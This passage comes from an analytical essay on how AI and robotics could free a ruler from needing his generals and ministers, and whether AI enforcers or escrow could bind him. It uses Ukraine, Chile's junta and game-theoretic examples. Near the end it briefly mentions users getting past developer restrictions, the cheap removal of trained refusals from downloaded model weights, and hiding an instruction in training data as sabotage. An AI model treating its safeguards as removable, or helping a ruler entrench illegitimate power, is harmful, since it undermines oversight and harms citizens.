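But public acceptance protects the ruler more than his supporters. If people obey him willingly, he has less need of supporters who would force them to. Acceptance would help the supporters only if people thought the ruler's right to govern depended partly on how he treated them, as they might where a constitution or religious custom guaranteed certain offices. Even then, someone would have to be able to act on the public's disapproval.

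A ruler may also keep his promises for reasons that do not depend on the general's troops, such as friendship, honour or a wish to be well remembered. He might also want people around him who can appreciate his success, or who will accept his son as the next ruler.

Generosity might also become cheaper for the ruler. If machines raised the island's revenue from 90 to 900, the captains' old wages of 75 would take 8 per cent of it instead of 83. The ruler could make all the captains rich and hardly notice the cost. But he could stop paying them at any moment, and they could do nothing about it. In Meng and colleagues' terms, power sharing would have become a spoils transfer.

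Kulveit and colleagues call a comparable outcome for humanity "relative disempowerment", in which people may be prosperous but have less and less influence over what happens. They call the worse alternative "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. A dispensable minister could end up in either position, depending on the character of the ruler and later that of his successor, who never promised the minister anything.

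### How far had replacement gone by late 2026?

AI can help a policeman or a soldier do his work without reducing his power to refuse it. One test of whether a ruler still needs someone's consent is whether the work would stop if that person stayed at home. If it would, the ruler has to persuade or replace him; otherwise, the ruler no longer needs his consent.

The war in Ukraine provides the clearest evidence on armies. Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, describes a Ukrainian front line increasingly held by machines. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that Ukrainian forces used ground robots for 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026. But robots accounted for at most 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations.

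Some commanders plan to replace soldiers with machines. Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, which draws on reporting by Reuters, reports that the Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026. The corps' commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said infantry did only about a tenth of the tasks it had done before drones dominated the battlefield. But the robots cannot cross some terrain, and factories cannot make enough of them, so Reuters expected human troops to remain essential for many tasks.

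Most of this work still needs people to take part remotely. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes a first generation of robotic fighting in which large numbers of machines work with humans and traditional weapons. In an early example, near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukraine attacked with dozens of ground robots and small drones, which it used for surveillance, mine clearing and machine-gun fire. According to Palladium, most systems on the battlefield need a continuous radio or fibre-optic link.

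Two missions from November 2026 show how far this had developed. In one, Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated the assault (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe did not think the loss would matter much, because Ukraine was building ground robots by the tens of thousands. In the other, an AI steered a robot for almost 20 kilometres, using a three-dimensional map that soldiers had made by scanning the route with a laser. Because the AI was steering, the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*). The crew still had a job, and could have refused to send the robot.

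A few weapons have gone beyond this. Palladium reports that both sides have used fully autonomous drones and that these drones have killed people. Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Guardian, "We strive for full autonomy," according to *militaries are going autonomous but will ai lead to new wars*.

Ukraine has an elected government that is short of soldiers, and it uses robots to defend the country rather than to guard the president against his own generals. Its experience shows what the machines can do, but it is not an example of a dictator using them. A front line is also a different test from a capital city, because robots that fail against an enemy with thousands of drones might still be able to surround a ministry.

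In the known cases, AI has helped police officers more than it has replaced them. Chinese counties with the Golden Shield system spent more on police and courts, and Iran's rulers still needed armed men in January 2026 despite their AI cameras.

In administration, China's Zero Trust system still depended on party inspectors and on officials willing to hand over their data. Veitch's American example is Palantir, a software company whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it aimed to become the government's central operating system. Veitch argues that it has been getting steadily closer to that goal. This may give the company considerable influence, but officials still use the software and sign the decisions. These cases don't show how many policemen or officials machines have replaced, so they can't rule out greater changes elsewhere.

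| Kind of work | What machines did in these cases | Whose refusal could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Carried supplies, evacuated the wounded, attacked positions | Most operators, mechanics and infantry |
| Policing | Identified suspects and alerted officers | Officers who make arrests or shoot |
| Administration | Searched records and flagged officials | Inspectors, judges and civil servants |

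However, a ruler can become much more independent without removing every human. Vision of Humanity's account of the 2026 Global Peace Index mentions a demonstration in which one person controlled more than 200 autonomous drones. At that rate, ten operators could control 2,000. The ruler would still need the consent of those ten people, any of whom could refuse to attack a crowd or a rebellious minister. But he could choose his brothers and cousins as operators, whereas with 2,000 soldiers he would have to trust many strangers and the officers who lead them.

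## Would a ruler accept a device that binds him, and who would supply it?

A ruler who expects to run his army through a few cousins has little reason to bind himself. But he may still need his general today, and the general may want better security than a promise. Whether they could agree on an AI enforcer depends on what each would lose without one, and on whether anyone would build one that both could trust.

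### What would make him agree?

Meng and colleagues argue that a ruler will share power only if his allies can punish him for refusing and will leave him alone if he agrees, and if he prefers the deal to a fight.

Allies need power of their own to punish a ruler who refuses an AI enforcer, because the enforcer does not exist until he agrees to it. Once it exists, it can at best preserve what that power won for them. A minister without troops will probably get its protection only if a general insists on including him.

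Allies can also punish a ruler by leaving, hiding their wealth or refusing to invest. Medieval kings gave towns charters and seats in parliament partly because merchants could hide their new wealth from trade from the tax collector. Research that Meng and colleagues cite found that officials in China respect the law more in regions where foreign investors dominate, since foreigners can take their money elsewhere. A financier may therefore keep some power over a ruler after machines have replaced the general's troops, as long as the ruler still needs the financier's money.

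An enforcer could do more to keep allies from turning on a ruler who has shared power. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among three warring parties and called for their armies to merge. Before the merger, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and by 1982 he had won. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) uses the case to show that sharing power can also give allies the means to overthrow a ruler, and that he may prefer to face a revolt rather than share power.

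Suppose a regime's income is worth 100, and a fight would destroy a fifth of it. The general would win 40 per cent of the time, so fighting is worth 32 to him and 48 to the ruler. He will fight unless he gets a lasting share. If the ruler makes him defence minister, his chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, and he will then accept no less than 56. That would leave the ruler 44, less than the 48 he expects from fighting now, so he would rather fight. Both men would prefer any share for the general between 32 and 52 to fighting, but the general cannot credibly promise not to use his new strength to demand more. Paine argues that the ally now has a commitment problem too.

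An enforcer that acted only after a breach would leave the general's chance of winning at 40 per cent, so he and the ruler could settle on, say, 40 for the general and 60 for the ruler. This is the best argument for such a device from the ruler's side. It fails if the general might capture the enforcer and use it as a weapon. In the example, the ruler will refuse any device that raises the general's chance of winning above 65 per cent.

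Some of the ruler's allies may object to the device even when he doesn't. Meng and colleagues report that generals often resist deals to bring former rebels into the army, partly because the deals reduce the generals' influence. A general whose troops already protect him might likewise oppose a device that gave every minister the same protection.

### Sabotage before the device works

The enforcer would need months of work before it controlled any accounts or weapons, and the ruler, like the one in Robert Powell's model, could use those months to undermine it.

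In the example with an income of 100, suppose sabotage costs the ruler 5 and, if it succeeds, lets him keep the general's whole share of 40. The ruler will try it if the chance of success is above 12.5 per cent. The general will still sign if that chance is below 20 per cent, because his share is then worth at least the 32 he could expect from fighting. Above 20 per cent he refuses. The ruler could promise him a larger share to make up for the risk, but that would also give the ruler more to gain from sabotage. If the chance of success is above 68 per cent, even a promise of the entire 100 won't persuade the general to sign.

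Sabotaging an AI system might mean hiding an instruction in the training data, having the engineers leave a bank account unconnected, or repeatedly postponing a delivery of chips. The general's best protection is to keep his troops out of the coup until the device has passed its tests. If he has to act sooner, the two sides can proceed in stages, with a payment into escrow before each battalion moves. Both methods take time, and plotters seldom have much of it.

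### Is there a right moment to sign?

A ruler has most reason to bind himself while he is weak, as in Meng's game. But the device must still restrain him later, whatever AI he has by then.

Suppose a ruler would gain 20 by cheating his general this year, and that better machines raise the gain by 30 per cent a year. An escrow of 100 would deter him for six years, when the gain reaches 97, but not in the seventh, when it reaches 125. To cover twenty years, the escrow would have to hold about 3,800, which he does not have when he signs.

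The penalty therefore has to grow with his power. He could agree to give the enforcer control of half the army's AI chips, including any he buys later, rather than a fixed number. Patell and Guest, who discuss the same problem between states, suggest escrow payments that rise as the economy grows, or deposits of things that AI cannot make plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

The period for adopting such a device would begin when the device was trustworthy enough to agree to and end when the ruler no longer needed his allies. It has already begun for an escrow that holds money under simple rules, but not for an enforcer that commands the army, because nobody can yet verify how a large model will behave in a crisis. For the enforcer it may never begin, since the advances that would make it more capable would also improve a machine force that could replace his allies, and verification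 methods lag behind both.

A ruler can exploit this uncertainty by offering to install the enforcer as soon as the technology is ready. In Paine's model, allies who expect a power-sharing deal later sometimes accept temporary payments now and put off a revolt. Waiting can be reasonable if they will have another chance to revolt, but it is a mistake if the ruler will have replaced them by then.

Allies who cannot get a trustworthy enforcer in time could ask for limits on the ruler's AI systems instead. The agreement would have to cover systems not yet built, so it should not name particular models. It could require the allies' consent for any system able to command troops, police the capital or run a ministry, whoever built it and whatever its official purpose. It would also have to cover computers abroad, software updates and models that help train other models. Unforeseen inventions would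 need their own rule, such as requiring the ruler to leave them switched off until all parties agree on terms. Such limits are easier to inspect than an AI judge's motives, but the general still has to enforce them with his own troops.

### How Chile's junta bound itself

Most theorists have held that a dictator cannot limit himself, since he can change or ignore any rule he makes. The political scientist Robert Barros challenges this in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* with the case of Chile, where the armed forces ruled from 1973 to 1990. Barros read the transcripts of the junta's meetings and concluded that General Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, was never the all-powerful ruler he is usually described as.

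Chile's junta consisted of the heads of the army, navy, air force and national police. In 1974 and 1975 they quarrelled over their powers and settled on written rules. Pinochet got the presidency, but the junta made the laws and had to agree unanimously, so any commander could block a law Pinochet wanted.

Pinochet then tried to take legislative power as well. The navy and air force commanders resisted, and the constitution of 1980 was the compromise. *Even Custom Shoes Bind* (Barros 2002) describes how the opposition dismissed it as a façade for more dictatorship because it kept the junta as it was. But when the constitution came into force in March 1981, it first restrained the officers themselves, although they had designed much of it to restrain future civilian politicians. The junta could no longer change the constitution by itself, and a new Constitutional Tribunal had to review the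 most important laws that filled in its details.

The constitution provided for a plebiscite in which citizens would accept or reject the commanders' candidate for the next presidential term. An honest vote was far from certain. The government had destroyed the electoral rolls in July 1974, and in September 1985 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (1985) found that it had still not rebuilt them. The junta's bill for an elections court would have had the court start work only after the plebiscite, but on 24 September 1985 the Tribunal required the court to oversee the plebiscite too (see Cruz-Coke Ossa, *La sentencia del Tribunal Constitucional de 24 de septiembre de 1985*). In April 1988 the Tribunal also objected to parts of the voting law and made the government complete it. By the end of June, about 6.5 million people had registered.

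The commanders chose Pinochet as their candidate. On 5 October 1988, according to Inter Press Service, 55.9 per cent voted no and 44 per cent yes.

Pinochet did not want to accept the result. According to a CIA informant quoted by the National Security Archive, the police refused an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations in the capital, so the disorder he had hoped for did not come. At one in the morning he called the junta to his office and presented a document for them to sign that would have given him extraordinary powers. He spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. A report by the DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agency, says that the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, refused twice. Pinochet asked the police chief, Rodolfo Stange, and the army's representative, Humberto Gordon, and when they refused too, he had to give way.

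Both the rules and the other commanders' forces bound Pinochet. He had prepared a document for the commanders to sign because he thought he needed their consent, and the Tribunal's rulings had helped produce a result that was hard to deny. But Matthei could refuse him in person because he commanded the air force. Pinochet was also unsure of his own army. Before the vote, the DIA had reported that most army officers favoured respecting a "no" unless there was massive violence. This evidence comes partly from informants, who may have had reasons to flatter Matthei, but it fits what Pinochet did next.

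Unanimity might have worked much less well in Chile without separate armed services. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, models a leader who can either bribe members of a legislature or repress those who vote against him. If there are nine members and bribing or repressing each costs 10, bribing everyone under a unanimity rule costs 90. But one member can block a measure alone, and repressing him costs only 10. If five votes are needed to pass a measure and five to block it, either method costs 50. Bandeira therefore favours majority rules. In Chile, a lone commander's veto was hard to override because he had armed men behind him.

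An AI enforcer could do the Tribunal's job, perhaps better, but it would not replace Matthei. If Pinochet had commanded a single machine force instead of four services, he might not have needed anyone's signature, even under the same rules.

### How the strong might reassure the weak

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could reassure its rivals about its AI, because rivals who expected the worst might attack first. Similarly, commanders might stage a coup before the machines arrive.

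In their formal models, generous gestures prove little. Suppose the ruler will gain 100 by cheating once he is strong, and he gives the general a palace worth 50 to show good faith. An honest ruler might do this, but a dishonest one would still come out 50 ahead, and he may be even keener to pay because he gains more from being trusted. Only a penalty for cheating can deter him, and it has to be at least 100. Patell and Guest add what they call the type shift problem. A ruler may be sincere when he signs but change once he has overwhelming power, or he may die and leave that power to someone else.

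One proposal combines several modest measures, such as diplomacy, more congressional control over the use of force, and written specifications that require American AI to respect other countries' sovereignty. These measures rely on legislators, voters and officials who might object to a broken promise. A dictator has few such people around him, and most of them are the allies he may want to cheat.

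Their more speculative measures suit him better.

| Measure between states | Version for a ruler and his allies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI chips in another country and use them remotely | The host cuts off the army's computers if the ruler cheats | The host has interests of its own |
| Build weapons that cannot operate in certain places | Army drones cannot fly over ministers' homes or the general's barracks | Men with rifles can go there |
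| Damage or lock the state's own assets if it strikes first | A purge shuts down the ruler's military AI | False alarms, and new systems outside the scheme |

Keeping the chips abroad solves a common problem with escrow. If the ruler gets a deposit back after ten years, he can wait ten years and then cheat. A deposit of chips never has to end, because he can use them every day for as long as he keeps his word. To escape the commitment, he would have to move against the general and the foreign data centre at the same time. A superpower with unmatched AI might manage that, but the ruler of an ordinary country hardly could, since his AI may intimidate his ministers but not neighbouring countries. In this respect he is easier to bind than the state Patell and Guest consider.

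They also find a precedent for automatic penalties in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party to it could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A general could ask for the same arrangement, in which his complaint would trigger the penalty and only a vote by the other factions could stop it.

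Allies need a longer-lasting commitment than rival states do. Patell and Guest observe that a rival state might need reassurance only until it catches up in AI or finds some other advantage, and that it may doubt whether the United States will ever get so far ahead. Meanwhile, it keeps its army and perhaps nuclear weapons. A dispensable general will not catch up, so he needs protection for life, and uncertainty about the machines may only make him feel safe enough to wait. Patell and Guest think that even states would struggle to make a credible promise when everyone is sure that one side will become overwhelmingly strong. I see no method here that works for allies who have already lost their power to punish the ruler, unless an outsider is willing to punish him for them.

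### Who would build it?

The companies with the most capable models have published rules that bear on both the enforcer and the machine force. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them to refuse to help any individual or small group, including Anthropic itself, seize or keep power illegitimately. It reasons that such attempts have always needed many willing people, and it wants a model's refusal to check them as a soldier's can. It judges legitimacy by whether someone gained power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rule out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life.

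Rules like these would plainly forbid a model to run a purge, but it is less clear whether they would forbid it to enforce a ruler's promises. An enforcer that held a dictator to a promised election would check his power, while one that divided stolen oil money fairly among four generals would make an illegitimate government more stable. A company that followed its own rules should probably refuse to build the second kind. That refusal might not leave the generals worse off if the same rules also denied the ruler machines to replace them.

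But the rules bind only the companies that adopt them, and only to the extent that training works. Patell and Guest note that users have often got models to do what their developers tried to prevent. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models and allows for specialised ones outside it. Governments can also press companies for exceptions.

A ruler could turn to a model whose weights anyone can download. Patell and Guest cite research showing that people with access to a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The factions could use the same model to build an enforcer without needing a foreign company's permission. But they would need engineers they all trusted, and the ruler could study his own copy for weaknesses.

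A state-built system would come from the ruler's own ministry or from a friendly government. His allies would have good reason to distrust the ministry, and few governments can build an advanced model. A foreign patron could both supply and guarantee one if the country were willing to let the patron judge its disputes.

A ruler who wants AI to replace his allies can find a supplier more easily than allies who want AI to protect them from him. He needs only one supplier who will obey him, while they need one that every member of the coalition trusts and that is willing to work for a dictatorship. The companies careful enough to earn that trust may also be the most likely to refuse the work.

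### What would it mean for everyone else?

People outside the coalition may benefit if its members can hold the ruler to his word. In Bandeira's model, citizens produce more if they believe the leader will not raise taxes after the harvest, and a legislature with good reasons to resist him can make them believe it. A ruler who cannot purge his generals at will may also find it harder to start a reckless war or order a massacre.

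Broken bargains can badly harm people who had no part in them. Sudan's army agreed to share power with civilians in 2019 and took it back in a coup two years later. The commanders who had ruled together then went to war with each other, and Bandeira cites reports that the war has driven more than 10 million people from their homes and may have killed 150,000. An enforcer that kept the commanders from fighting would have greatly helped those people, even if it had done nothing for democracy.

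The opposite view is that citizens have their best chance of overthrowing a regime when its ruling coalition is divided. Suppose they rise up once every ten years. If a divided regime loses half the time, it will last 20 years on average. If an enforcer keeps the coalition united and the regime loses only one time in ten, it will last 100 years on average. Patell and Guest warn of a similar danger in their own proposals, because technology that can lock in respect for sovereignty could lock in malicious principles just as well.

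The Chilean case supports both views. Barros argues that the rules among the commanders held the regime together and help explain why it lasted sixteen and a half years. When the commanders agreed, no law restrained them, and the courts failed to protect people from the massive repression after the coup. Yet the same rules stopped Pinochet from overturning the vote that removed him.

The Chilean bargain gave outsiders a date on which they could vote no. An enforcer can work without such a clause. Generals who want security for life have reason to leave it out, and the coalition would have reason to include it only if citizens could punish all of its members. A developer asked to build the device could insist on a guaranteed vote and a public way to check that the system would respect the result, but the coalition could then look for a less demanding supplier.
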